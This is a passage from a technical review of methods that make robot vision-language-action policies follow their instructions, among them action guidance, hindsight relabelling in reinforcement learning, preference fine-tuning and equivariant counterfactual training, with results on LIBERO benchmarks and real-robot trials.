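In tasks with several steps, guidance was most useful for stopping the robot partway through a familiar sequence. After 20 demonstrations of putting an apple and then a banana on a tray, π0.5 moved both fruits in eight of ten trials when told to move only the apple. With CAG, it stopped after the apple in seven. The trial counts do not show improvement on all the multi-step variants, although Fang and colleagues state that success improved on all of them. Successes fell from five to four when the instruction reversed the order of the fruits, and did not change when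 the robot had to pour Sprite or Fanta instead of Coke.

### Guidance with additional demonstrations

Fang and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations for four of the less familiar tasks, while keeping 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task. Each cell shows successes in ten trials without and with CAG.

| Demonstrations per less familiar task | Left cup | Right cup | Cup on plate | Cup in basket | Total out of 40 |
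|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 8 |
| 1 | 1 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 2 → 7 | 2 → 6 | 8 → 20 |
| 2 | 4 → 8 | 2 → 5 | 8 → 9 | 8 → 8 | 22 → 30 |

With no demonstrations, CAG helped only on the plate task, which π0.5 could already complete sometimes. The other three tasks stayed at zero. This fits Fang and colleagues' statement that guidance cannot create a skill the policy lacks. It also fits the bound on how much information the instruction adds about the task. If the opening image identifies the scene, the instruction adds 0 bits when only the usual task has demonstrations, about 0.5 bits with one demonstration of each alternative, and about 0.8 bits with two.

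Adding a second demonstration per task helped about as much as adding guidance. The policy succeeded 20 times with one demonstration per task and CAG, and 22 times with two demonstrations and no guidance. Using both gave the best result, so guidance complements methods such as CAST that add alternative actions to the training data. Each cell had only ten trials, so the results for individual tasks are uncertain.

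CAG also slows each prediction. π0.5 predicted a chunk of 15 actions in 80 milliseconds without guidance, 127 with the training-free version and 133 with the separate model. The separate model increased the memory needed from 8.5 to 16.5 GB and took about an hour to train on the real-robot data with eight H100 processors.

### Other ways to correct the action

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, object that CAG's linear formula amplifies noise and can push actions outside the range seen in training. They split the velocity predicted with the instruction into a part parallel to the vision-only velocity and a part perpendicular to it, v_⊥, and amplify only the perpendicular part:

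v_guided = v_cond + γ · v_⊥.

They describe this as removing the visual bias, but the formula leaves the parallel part at its original size. The one-dimensional example has no perpendicular part, so an action of −0.2 stays at −0.2 and the arm never turns towards the named object. With more dimensions, the method can turn the arm aside but can't reverse its movement along the vision-only direction.

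The complete method, which also alters the model's internal features, raised π0.5's average success on LIBERO from 96.9% to 98.5% and reached 69.1% on LIBERO-Plus. Neither benchmark's main tests include instructions for a different task in a familiar scene, so these scores don't show that the perpendicular correction follows instructions better than CAG does.

*DeRail* (2026) replaces the vision-only prediction with predictions for competing instructions. It studies what happens when the user changes the instruction partway through a task, for example from the red block to the blue one after the gripper has approached the red block. The method looks for other tasks whose demonstrations passed close to the gripper's current position and corrects the action by

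a_final = a_target + λ · Σₕ (a_target − aₕ) / dₕ,

where aₕ is the prediction for competing task h and dₕ is the gripper's average distance from the nearest demonstrated positions for that task. A closer competing task therefore produces a stronger correction. The formula applies to the arm's movement but leaves the command to open or close the gripper unchanged.

A competing instruction resembles the policy's training data, whereas an empty one may disrupt the policy, as it seems to do with π0. When the instruction changed between steps 15 and 21 of CALVIN tasks, guidance raised success from 5.8% to 54.6% for π0.5 and from 6.7% to 45.4% for π0, but only from 5.4% to 13.8% for OpenVLA-OFT. Later changes were harder to correct. When the instruction changed between steps 21 and 27, success for π0.5 rose from 0.8% to 14.2%.

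The method needs a list of possible tasks and demonstrations of each, though a simpler version uses only the original instruction as the competing one. The policies had already mastered the old and new tasks separately, so the results show that guidance can help them switch between learned behaviours, but don't test new combinations. When Yang and colleagues tested new combinations, CAG helped π0.5 but did little for π0 and GR00T.

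Guidance fails when the instruction barely changes the predicted action. *DeRail* includes a state in which π0.5 predicts almost the same movement for four different instructions. The differences between those instructions persist through the model's vision-language part but become much weaker in its action expert. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports a similar result in a wider set of policies. When the instruction named a different visible object, all of them mostly picked up the scene's original target, although their intermediate action predictions responded to changes in the instruction. CAG adjusts only the final prediction, so it cannot recover information that the policy lost earlier.

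Guidance can amplify a wrong response to the instruction. In trajectory retrieval, the two predictions differ clearly, but amplifying the difference pushes the arm further towards where the named object stood in training. LIBERO-CF changes the instruction in a fixed scene, so it doesn't test whether guidance can follow an object that has moved. The real-robot trials did vary object positions, so success there is better evidence of goal binding, but Fang and colleagues don't break down the results by how far each object was from its position in the demonstrations.

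## Rewarding instruction compliance (Learning from Hindsight)

Reinforcement learning can change how a policy responds to the instruction, whereas guidance amplifies the response the policy already has. The robot attempts a task, each attempt (called a rollout) receives a reward, and training makes the actions in high-reward rollouts more probable. The reward is usually 1 if the robot completed the instructed task and 0 if it did not, but a policy can often get a reward of 1 without using the instruction.

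### When reward depends on the instruction

R(τ, l) is the reward of rollout τ under instruction l, and training maximises its average over scenes, instructions and rollouts. If every episode in one kitchen comes with "put the bowl on the stove", and every episode in another comes with "put the mug in the drawer", a vision-only policy that learns one task per kitchen gets the maximum average reward of 1. Maximising the reward therefore doesn't favour a policy that uses the instruction over one that ignores it.

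Now suppose that all episodes in the first kitchen start from the same image, but half ask for the bowl on the stove and half for the bowl in the drawer. The bowl can't end up in both places, so a vision-only policy earns at most 0.5, while a policy that uses the instruction can earn 1. In general, when the tasks in each scene exclude one another,

best vision-only reward = E[ maxₗ p(l | v) ],

where p(l | v) is the share of episodes in scene v that come with instruction l. With 95 stove episodes and five drawer episodes, the ceiling is 0.95, so ignoring the instruction costs only five points of success.

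The reward also has to check what the instruction specifies. If the instruction is "lift the red block" but lifting any block earns the reward, the word "red" has no effect on the reward. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) notes that the reward depends on the task and not on the wording that produced the rollout, and uses other wordings to elicit successful rollouts. *VLA Grounder* (2026) keeps the robot policy frozen and rewards a separate module for rewriting the user's instruction into commands that the policy carries out successfully. Task success can then rise without the policy becoming more sensitive to language.

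A policy can earn full reward by memorizing a motion for each instruction, even when several instructions share a scene. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 after further training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with reward for success on LIBERO's training scenes and instructions. When objects swapped places or the instruction asked for a new task, success stayed within four points of its value before that training on every suite, including Goal, where the policy has to use the instruction. But π0.5 already completed nearly all the training tasks, so there was little reward left to gain.

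*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning more broadly. PPO made policies substantially more robust in carrying out movements, moderately better at handling changes in meaning, and no better at handling changes in appearance. A higher success rate after reinforcement learning may therefore come mostly from better movement.

### Relabelling during reinforcement learning

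A policy that always puts the bowl on the stove gets no reward under the drawer instruction, so it has no successful attempts to learn from. Hindsight relabelling can make these failures useful for training by pairing them with instructions that describe what the policy did. DIAL relabelled a fixed dataset, whereas here the relabelled behaviour comes from the policy being trained.

*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu et al., 2019) trained an agent to push coloured objects in simulated scenes to satisfy instructions, such as one requiring a cyan rubber ball behind a green sphere. After each push, a program checked whether the new arrangement satisfied the instruction and supplied statements that were true of the arrangement. Hindsight instruction relabelling, the paper's method, used these statements as new instructions. Without it, rewards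 were too rare for the agent to learn well. Each scene allowed many instructions and the reward depended on which one the agent had received, so a vision-only policy could not do well.

Jiang and colleagues also tested new combinations by removing every training instruction with "red" in its first half. The agent completed 8.1 of the held-out instructions per episode, compared with 20.1 of the training instructions. A second agent, which received each instruction as a code with the same information but no word structure, completed 0.8 held-out instructions, and an agent acting at random completed 0.2. "Red" could still appear in the second half of training instructions, so the first agent probably learned the word there and applied it in a new position. This is good evidence of goal binding, although the agent chose from a small set of pushes and did not have to control an arm.

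*Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Röder, Eppe and Wermter, 2022) used a simulated arm that had to reach one of two objects. If the instruction named the green cube but the arm touched the blue one, the method HEIR used a program to relabel the attempt "reach the blue cube". A second method, HIPSS, replaced the program with a network that learned to predict the instruction by training on the arm's successful attempts.

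With nine colours and three shapes, success was about 40% without relabelling, 30% with HEIR and 65% with HIPSS. A policy that ignored the instruction and went straight to one object would succeed about half the time, so the HIPSS result suggests some use of language, unless the arm often tried both objects.

Surprisingly, HEIR's correct labels led to worse results than HIPSS's labels, which had a word-level accuracy of only 70–85%. Röder and colleagues suggest that the noise made the policy more robust. They also point out that a policy may interpret the instruction correctly but move badly. Rewarding that movement under a new instruction can then disturb what the policy has learned. They did not test either explanation.

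### How Learning from Hindsight works

These methods relied on simulated scenes with a simple, fixed vocabulary. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, use a vision-language model to relabel videos of a VLA's failures. Their method, LfH, adds to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which runs the policy several times on the same instruction and compares the rewards. Rollout i receives the advantage

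Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and δ is a small constant. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative one less probable. If every rollout fails, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing.

When a group's average reward is below 0.8, LfH picks one of its failed rollouts at random. The vision-language model receives the video and a list of the objects in the scene, and checks whether the gripper touched anything. If not, it outputs "Nothing" and LfH discards the relabelling. Otherwise, it writes one short instruction that describes what the robot did.

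The model then checks every rollout in the group against this new instruction in a separate query. It compares the first and last frames and answers yes, no or unsure, which gives a reward of 1, 0 or 0.5. All rollouts in the group must share this instruction because GRPO compares their rewards with one another.

Suppose four rollouts all fail at "put the green container in the bowl", and LfH relabels the group "put the tape in the bowl".

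| What the robot did | Original reward | Original advantage | New reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the tape in the bowl | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Moved the container towards the bowl | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Touched nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Left the tape at the bowl's edge, unclear whether inside | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The policy learns to favour the tape over the container when the instruction names the tape. Another group from the same scene may receive an instruction about the container. Relabelling can therefore give one scene several instructions that reward different behaviour, even if the user asks for only one task.

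But if all four rollouts put the tape in the bowl, they all get a reward of 1 under the new instruction and the advantages are zero again. LfH therefore can't correct a policy that repeats the same task every time. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that repetitive rollouts leave little to relabel, and they found that LfH worked best with moderate randomness in the policy's actions.

The update also has to allow for the fact that the robot acted under the original instruction l and not the new one, l′. An exact correction multiplies the ratio π(a | v, l′) / π_old(a | v, l) over all steps up to the current one, where π_old is the policy that produced the rollout. Over long rollouts, this product becomes useless, with a median of about 2 × 10⁻¹². LfH uses only the current step's ratio, which has a median of 0.94. This introduces some bias but keeps training stable. The complete objective is

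J = J_GRPO + λ · min(J_hindsight, c),

where λ sets the weight of the relabelled groups and the cap c stops a few bad labels from dominating the update.

### Sample efficiency

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO tasks that keep LIBERO's scenes but change the instructed object, goal or action. They trained separately on each suite's ten changed tasks, with four random seeds. Learning from Hindsight (LfH) reached GRPO's final performance in about six training steps, while GRPO needed about 30. On three of the suites, those steps took 384 and 1,920 rollouts respectively. LfH also did better than GRPO with rewards from RoboMETER, a model that scores partial progress towards the original instruction.

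The gain seems to come from matching instructions to behaviour. Rephrasing the original instruction, rescoring rollouts under that instruction, and assigning random rewards each did little better than plain GRPO. Removing the object list, the "Nothing" answer or the "unsure" answer made LfH less efficient. Using a vision-language model with 30 billion parameters instead of 235 billion kept most of the benefit. Relabelling with the larger model took about 155 seconds per training step on eight H100 processors.

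The improvement can be modest in absolute terms. After 20 steps on the Goal suite, success was 29.1% with LfH and 22.8% with GRPO. The main comparison measures each task's gain relative to its starting success rate, so a rise from 1% to 10% counts 18 times as much as one from 50% to 75%.

These results also don't show that the policy got better at following instructions in general, because it trained on the changed instructions. Outside the Goal suite, it could earn the reward by learning a new usual task for each scene. The relabelled instructions make this less likely, but testing for it would require giving the trained policy both the old and the new instruction in the same scene. The grounding rate that Fang and colleagues use on LIBERO-CF would show which object the policy went for.

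The real-robot experiment has the same limitation. Xu and colleagues trained π0.5 on nine tasks, none of which involved putting an object in the bowl, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to put the green container there. Success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 rollouts with LfH and to 22% with GRPO, with one training run each. The original policy often grasped the tape whatever the instruction, so the robot must have started choosing the container more often. But because the target instruction never changed, the policy might have learned to take the container regardless of the instruction.

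### Wrong labels and unseen instructions

The clearest evidence that labels have to match the behaviour comes from a simulated task, "close the microwave". The initial policy never succeeded and often moved a mug instead. With LfH, success eventually rose to 94% and the policy no longer went for the mug. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups but kept the same rollouts, rewards and advantages, success fell to 0%.

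Shuffling is a much more severe error than a vision-language model would normally make, so this test doesn't show how many wrong labels LfH can tolerate. The model does make mistakes, as in one example where the robot was told to put a wine bottle in a bowl and the model wrote a new label wrongly describing it as having poured out the contents.

To test policies on unseen instructions, Xu and colleagues trained them on the changed Object tasks and evaluated them on Spatial tasks in new scenes. LfH did better on five of eight instructions, equally well on two and worse on one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the scenes changed along with the instructions, even a clear advantage would not have isolated the effect of language. They also report preliminary gains when objects moved and the instruction stayed the same.

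### A reward learned from mismatched instructions

Kondoh and colleagues avoid new rollouts altogether. Their method, CounterAlign, learns a reward from demonstrations and uses it for offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed dataset. One network, D_rel, learns to tell recorded combinations of image, instruction and action from mismatched ones. Its wrong instructions are neither nearly synonymous with the true one nor obviously unrelated to it. A second network, D_adv, learns to tell recorded actions from the policy's own. The reward is

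r = (1 − w) · log D_adv(l, v, a) + w · log D_rel(l, v, a),

where w sets the balance between them. The policy then imitates the demonstrations, giving more weight to actions with a higher estimated advantage. It still sees only recorded actions with their true instructions, so the method should help most where several recorded tasks share a scene.

Kondoh and colleagues trained π0.5 on ordinary LIBERO and tested it on LIBERO-PRO's changed instructions, which were not in the training data. Each cell in the table shows success over 100 trials.

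| Training method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 55% | 10% | 17% | 17% |
| Offline reinforcement learning without relabelling | 60% | 22% | 29% | 14% |
| CounterAlign | 63% | 26% | 46% | 29% |

This comparison does change the instruction in a fixed scene. Relabelling added 17 points on Goal, where the tasks share a scene, and 15 on Long, but only three to four on the other suites. Averaged over the suites, it added about ten points when the instruction changed and three when objects moved, which suggests it made the policy more sensitive to instructions. However, much of the gain over imitation came from offline reinforcement learning, and the results don't show which object the robot went for when it failed. The baseline is also uncertain, because π0.5 averages 25% here but only 1% in the *APT* results for the same kind of change.

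### Preference fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning replaces the numerical reward with pairs of rollouts, one chosen and one rejected. Direct preference optimization, a method from language-model training, raises the probability of the chosen rollout relative to the rejected one. For chosen rollout τ⁺ and rejected rollout τ⁻ under the same instruction, the loss is

L = −E log S( β · [ log π(τ⁺ | l) / π_ref(τ⁺ | l) − log π(τ⁻ | l) / π_ref(τ⁻ | l) ] ),

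where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), π_ref is the policy before preference training, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from it.

Having an instruction in the loss doesn't force the policy to use it. If every pair from a scene prefers the bowl on the stove, a vision-only policy can bring the loss close to zero. Suppose instead that one pair prefers the stove rollout under the stove instruction, and a second prefers the drawer rollout under the drawer instruction. If both π and π_ref ignore language, the bracket has some value d for the first pair and −d for the second. The two losses then add up to

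−log S(βd) − log S(−βd) ≥ 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39.

Only a policy that uses the instruction can go lower, so compliance training needs both orderings in the same scene.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, applied this loss to whole rollouts from OpenVLA, the predecessor of OpenVLA-OFT. They ranked the rollouts for each task by

score = λ₁ · log π(τ | l) + λ₂ · R_cost + λ₃ · success,

where R_cost is higher for rollouts that incur lower costs, such as fewer collisions or a shorter path. A vision-language model splits the task into stages, and a language model writes the cost functions. GRAPE then pairs the best rollouts with the worst, trains on the pairs and repeats the process.

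Across 30 real-robot tasks, average success was 50.3% with GRAPE, 39.3% with preferences over individual steps and 32.3% with supervised fine-tuning. Some rejected rollouts may have failed because the robot took the wrong object, so GRAPE can penalise non-compliance, but it can also reject rollouts for a dropped object or a collision. The first term also favours behaviour that the policy is already likely to produce, which could include a scene's usual task. Zhang and colleagues tested instructions about spatial directions, but the overall success rates don't show whether the robot chose targets better or moved better.

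Later work has mostly built preference pairs for goals other than instruction compliance. *NORA-1.5* (2025) combines a predicted-goal reward with distance from the expert's action, and *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) learns from human corrections and failures. *VISTA* (2026) uses preferences to tie actions more closely to the image, which is a separate problem from ignored instructions.

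Very little work uses pairs that differ mainly in instruction compliance. *VLP* (2025) comes close by training a model to prefer videos that match an instruction over videos from another task, but that model scores behaviour and does not control the robot. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) ranks trajectories partly by how well language and action agree. In navigation, *AVERT-VLN* (2026) goes back to the last point where the robot was on course, then prefers a corrected decision over the one that took it off course. Both decisions have the same images and instruction, so the pair isolates the mistake. None of these methods is built around the reversed pairs that would rule out a vision-only solution.

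### Changing only the instruction at a stalled state

In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how sensitive policies are to instructions on long kitchen tasks. They saved 500 simulator states in which one of two released policies had stopped making progress, then continued from each state with a different instruction. The policies were 4.6 times as likely to complete the next step when the instruction named it (for example, "Turn on the front right burner of the stove") as when the researchers repeated the instruction for the whole task, a gain of 10.5 percentage points. In a test on 228 of the states, paraphrasing the original instruction made no clear difference, and naming the wrong step lowered task success. The policies therefore responded to the instruction's meaning, but they usually remained stuck even with the right one.

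Tao and colleagues then had a vision-language model coach the policies by naming each next step, kept the successful rollouts and relabelled them with the original whole-task instruction. Fine-tuning one of the policies on these rollouts, mixed with human demonstrations, raised its success rate without the coach from 47.4% to 59.3%. The method selects rollouts to imitate by whether they succeeded, without a reward model. Because the relabelled rollouts contain no step-by-step instructions, the policy has to infer the next step from the image and the overall task. The higher success rate shows that the policy needs less help to continue, but not that it follows a changed instruction more reliably.

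## Testing and training for the right target (Equivariant Counterfactual Training)

A policy can respond to the meaning of its instruction and still choose the wrong task. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen and colleagues examined how this happens by testing the official versions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO-PRO, where some changes leave the demonstrated movement valid and others require a different one. The table shows average success over the four suites.

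| Change | Different movement needed? | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | No | 96% | 92% |
| New object appearance | Usually not | 87% | 77% |
| Objects swapped, same instruction | Yes | 27% | 1% |
| New task, same scene | Yes | 26% | 20% |

LIBERO-PRO's released evaluation code gives policies the wrong instruction on new tasks. It takes the instruction from a file name that still describes the original task but checks success against the new one, so a policy that follows its instruction perfectly would fail. Chen and colleagues corrected this fault. Kondoh and colleagues report an average of 25% for π0.5 on new tasks, so they probably gave it the right instructions too. The 1% that the *APT* paper reports for π0.5 may come from the faulty code.

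The new tasks are feasible. A scripted controller given every object's position completed 90 of 100 trials with new targets on the Object suite, where π0.5 succeeded 11% of the time.

### What the robot does instead

Chen and colleagues ran π0.5 with a changed instruction or scene 381 times to find out what it does when it fails. A person compared each rollout with the original task, the changed task and the other tasks in the training data. The robot repeated a familiar behaviour in 69% of rollouts and did what the change required, at least approximately, in 27%. In the other 4%, its behaviour broke down and matched no recognisable task.

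| Suite | Original task | Another training task | Mixture of tasks | Changed task | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| Object | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Goal | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Long | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 |

A second person labelled 117 of the rollouts independently and agreed in 91% of them about whether the behaviour was a familiar one.

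The 27% overstates how well the policy performs. Of the 101 rollouts in that group, 72 involved a target that had moved by only 10 cm or a new description of where the object was. A familiar movement can still succeed under those changes. In the remaining 291 rollouts, the robot did what the change required 10% of the time and followed a familiar behaviour 87% of the time.

The 44 Goal rollouts that switched to another training task are the clearest evidence of trajectory retrieval. All the Goal tasks share a scene, so the image could not have prompted the switch. When several parts of the instruction changed at once, the robot performed another training task in 21 of 30 rollouts. The cause is less clear in the other suites, where the robot repeated the original task, because a vision shortcut would have the same result. The 69% therefore probably includes both trajectory retrieval and vision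 shortcuts, although Chen and colleagues call both "instruction-action binding".

The robot still used its cameras after choosing the wrong target. In nine Object rollouts, Chen and colleagues kept the instruction, put a different object in the named object's usual place and then moved the replacement by 10 cm. The arm went for the wrong object all nine times and followed it to its shifted position, so π0.5 was adjusting a familiar movement to the object's location rather than replaying fixed coordinates.

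GR00T N1.7 behaved similarly. It followed a familiar behaviour in 73% of the same 381 cases and did what the change required in 14%.

### Reading and replacing the internal state

π0.5's vision-language model turns the image and instruction into vectors that the action expert reads when it generates a movement. Chen and colleagues tested whether these vectors reveal which wrong task the robot will perform. They took 45 Goal rollouts in which the robot had switched to another training task. For each one, they compared the vectors from the changed instruction with those from the same image and each of the ten training instructions.

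In 34 of the 45 cases, the closest match was the task the robot actually performed, and in 43 that task was among the three closest. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified that task in 22 cases. So the vectors contain information about the coming mistake beyond what word overlap explains.

To test whether the vectors also influence the robot's movement, Chen and colleagues replaced them during rollouts on the Object suite. The robot stayed in one task's scene, but at every prediction the action expert received vectors computed from another task's opening image and instruction. They tested all 50 valid pairs of tasks, four times each.

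With the replacement, the arm ended nearer the substituted task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of the 200 control rollouts, which kept vectors from the original task. A similar replacement in GR00T N1.7 redirected the arm in 121 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of the controls. Neither policy completed a substituted task, and completions of the original task fell from 200 to 0.

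The replacement vectors stayed fixed as the arm moved, so the action expert had no current view of the scene. This probably explains why the robot completed no tasks. The vectors also contained information from the other task's image, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the instruction from that of the image. The effect also varied across pairs. For π0.5, the vectors redirected the arm in all four rollouts for 25 pairs and in none for 21.

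A smaller experiment kept the image fixed and, for a single prediction, swapped in vectors from another instruction. The resulting change in movement was closer in direction to the demonstration of that instruction's task (average cosine similarity 0.44) than to demonstrations of other tasks (0.18). This is better evidence that the instruction influences which familiar movement the policy selects, though it covers only one action chunk.

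### Measuring whether an encoded instruction controls the action

*Encoded but Not in Control* separately measures a policy's sensitivity to the instruction, its encoding of the target, and the instruction's contribution to the action. It covers π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. The first test changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. The real-world trials used six scenes.

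| Policy and setting | Went for named object | Completed named task | Went for original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO Object | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO Object | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, LIBERO Object | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO Object | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
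| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Training a model to predict future images therefore did not solve the problem.

These policies were still sensitive to language. When a random sentence replaced the instruction, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on the Object suite and from 98.0% to 11.7% on Goal. Replacing only the nouns with random ones reduced success less, to 96.6% on Object and 81.5% on Goal.

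The paper also looks for sensitivity inside the network. Its "action lens" applies the policy's own output layers to the features at an intermediate layer, which gives an early estimate â of the action. The distance between the estimates under the new and original instructions is

D = ‖â_new − â_original‖² / d,

where d is the number of action values compared. In all four policies, a random sentence generally changed the estimate most, followed by the name of another visible object and then the name of an absent one. However, the analysis uses one successful rollout per policy, and D measures only the size of a change. A large D could come from a movement towards the named object or away from it.

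Linear classifiers tested whether the policies encoded the new target by predicting it from the average features of the instruction's words. They were almost perfectly accurate for both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning. But those features come from words that name the object, so a classifier could succeed even if the policy never connected the name with anything in the image. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but π0.5's attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot picked up.

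The last measure estimates how much the instruction contributes to the action. For each action token, it sums each input token's attention-weighted features across all layers and compares the sizes of these sums. Instruction tokens account for 26–28% of the total for π0.5 on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin and 9.7% on the real robot. For GR00T N1.7, they account for 18–23% on LIBERO, about 12% on RoboTwin and 13.5% on the real robot.

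The paper describes these contributions as weak, but a quarter of the total is not obviously weak for one short sentence, and even a small contribution can determine which of two targets the policy chooses. The measure also counts any instruction information already in the image tokens as part of the image's contribution. The paper notes that its internal analyses do not establish why the policies fail.

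A policy's sensitivity to its instruction can also change during a task. *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) compared an old and a new instruction on the same images. At the start, the new instruction shifted 16% of the policy's attention on the main image, and the predicted movements went to a different bowl. Later in the rollout, it shifted only 6%, and the movements went to the old bowl under both instructions. The policy still attended to the new instruction, and the word "cabinet" still received the most attention.

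### Two routes from the instruction to the action

Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence about the cause in π0.5 by blocking parts of the network. Either image tokens attend to the instruction and pass on the named object's location, or the action expert attends to the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each of these routes in turn during 200 trials in which the named object had moved.

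| Blocked route | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Neither | 29 of 200 |
| Through the image tokens | 0 of 200 |
| Directly to the action expert | 64 of 200 |

The instruction therefore guides the arm in two ways that can conflict. The route through the image helps the arm find the object, while the direct route steers it towards the object's usual place. In the original scenes the two routes agree, and π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. Ordinary training does little to favour one route over the other.

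π0 makes similar mistakes, but blocking either route did not help it reach moved objects. Attention from the object's name followed the object to its new position in π0.5 but not in π0. So a policy may have lost the ability to find the named object, or it may have the ability and fail to act on it, and the arm's behaviour alone doesn't show which.

Zhang and colleagues used this finding to design a form of guidance that needs no training:

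v_guided = v + 5 · (v − v_no image route) − (v − v_no direct route),

where v is the velocity that π0.5 predicts while generating an action chunk. The second term amplifies the image route, and the third removes the effect of the direct route. For the second term, they block only the main camera's access to the object names. On three LIBERO-PRO suites with moved objects, success rose from 31.7% to 44.7%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

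CAG amplifies the whole instruction, which strengthens both routes. It lowered success with moved objects to 29.6%. When the alphabet soup had moved, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 trials without CAG and in 5 of 50 with it. Most of the wrong grasps landed on the butter, which stood in the soup's usual place, so CAG had made the policy rely more on trajectory retrieval.

Separating the routes also helped with new targets, but less. On LIBERO-PRO's new tasks, guidance raised the share of trials in which the gripper first closed on the right object from 44.6% to 50.4%, and the success rate from 29.6% to 34.3%. On three suites of Fang and colleagues' LIBERO-CF, the share of correct first grasps rose from 17.7% to 30.9%. The method can amplify only what the policy has already learned. It did not help with the BBQ sauce, whose name did not direct attention to the right object.

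### Same instruction, different scene

Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), Chen and colleagues' method, changes the training data so that a remembered motion no longer works. If every recording with the instruction "put the bowl on the stove" shows nearly the same movement, a policy can learn the movement from the instruction alone. The information that the image adds once the instruction is known is

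I(a; v | l) = H(a | l) − H(a | v, l).

When the instruction alone determines the action, the image adds no information about it. If the bowl is on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half, the image adds one bit about which way to reach. ECT therefore keeps the instruction fixed and changes the scene so that the correct action changes, whereas CAST keeps the image fixed and changes the instruction.

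For LIBERO, Chen and colleagues made the additional demonstrations in simulation:

1. They mirrored the arrangement of objects, shifted it, or did both, leaving the robot where it was.
2. They transformed the gripper's recorded path in the same way.
3. A controller followed the new path in the new scene and recorded the movement that the arm achieved.
4. They kept the new demonstration only if it completed the task.

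The replay is necessary because the robot's base stays in place. The arm has to bend differently to reach a mirrored position, so reversing the recorded commands might not work.

Each original demonstration (v, l, a) then has a counterpart (v′, l, a′) with the same instruction. The ECT loss trains on both in one update:

L_ECT = E[ L(v, l, a) + L(v′, l, a′) ],

where L is the ordinary imitation loss. In π0.5, both halves of a pair also use the same random noise and the same step of the flow-matching process.

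The formula contains no term that compares the two actions. Over the whole dataset, it equals ordinary imitation on equal numbers of originals and counterparts. Pairing changes which examples share an update, so a step that improved one movement at the expense of the other would immediately show up in the loss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge they don't know exactly why pairing helps. Their paired version also changes the balance of examples and shares the noise, so any gain could come from those changes.

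### The image must show which action is right

The first scenes that Chen and colleagues built for the Object suite made the policy much worse. They mirrored each scene front to back, which required a different reach but left the most prominent objects in similar parts of the camera image. The table shows results from small training runs on this suite alone.

| Added demonstrations | Success on original tasks | Success with objects swapped |
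|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| Mirrored front to back | 23.8% | 3.0% |
| Mirrored left to right | 93.2% | 1.0% |
| Mirrored front to back, then shifted | 97.4% | 1.6% |
| Mirrored on both axes, then shifted | 95.6% | 7.6% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop from 94% to 24% to the similarity of the images. With the mirrored demonstrations, the instruction alone was not enough to choose a movement, and the images did not make the choice clear either. Shifting the objects after mirroring made the scenes look different and restored success.

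Similar images may not fully explain the low success, because a policy that chose one of the two movements at random would still succeed about half the time. The policy may also have switched between the movements partway through, since it plans a new chunk of actions every few steps. Varied recorded actions are not enough if the images don't show which action belongs to which scene. In these small runs, success with swapped objects also stayed low when the images were distinguishable. The much better results below come from training on all four suites together.

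### Separating the data from the loss

The main comparison is between three versions of π0.5, all trained with the language model frozen and with the same number of steps and examples. Each result is the average of three training runs.

| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped: standard | 52.7% | 38.3% | 41.3% | 12.7% | 36.3% |
| Objects swapped: ECT data | 72.1% | 71.1% | 51.8% | 29.5% | 56.1% |
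| Objects swapped: ECT data and loss | 74.4% | 70.8% | 55.5% | 34.7% | 58.9% |
| New task: standard | 22.3% | 23.0% | 20.6% | 19.5% | 21.4% |
| New task: ECT data | 18.5% | 37.3% | 40.7% | 22.3% | 29.7% |
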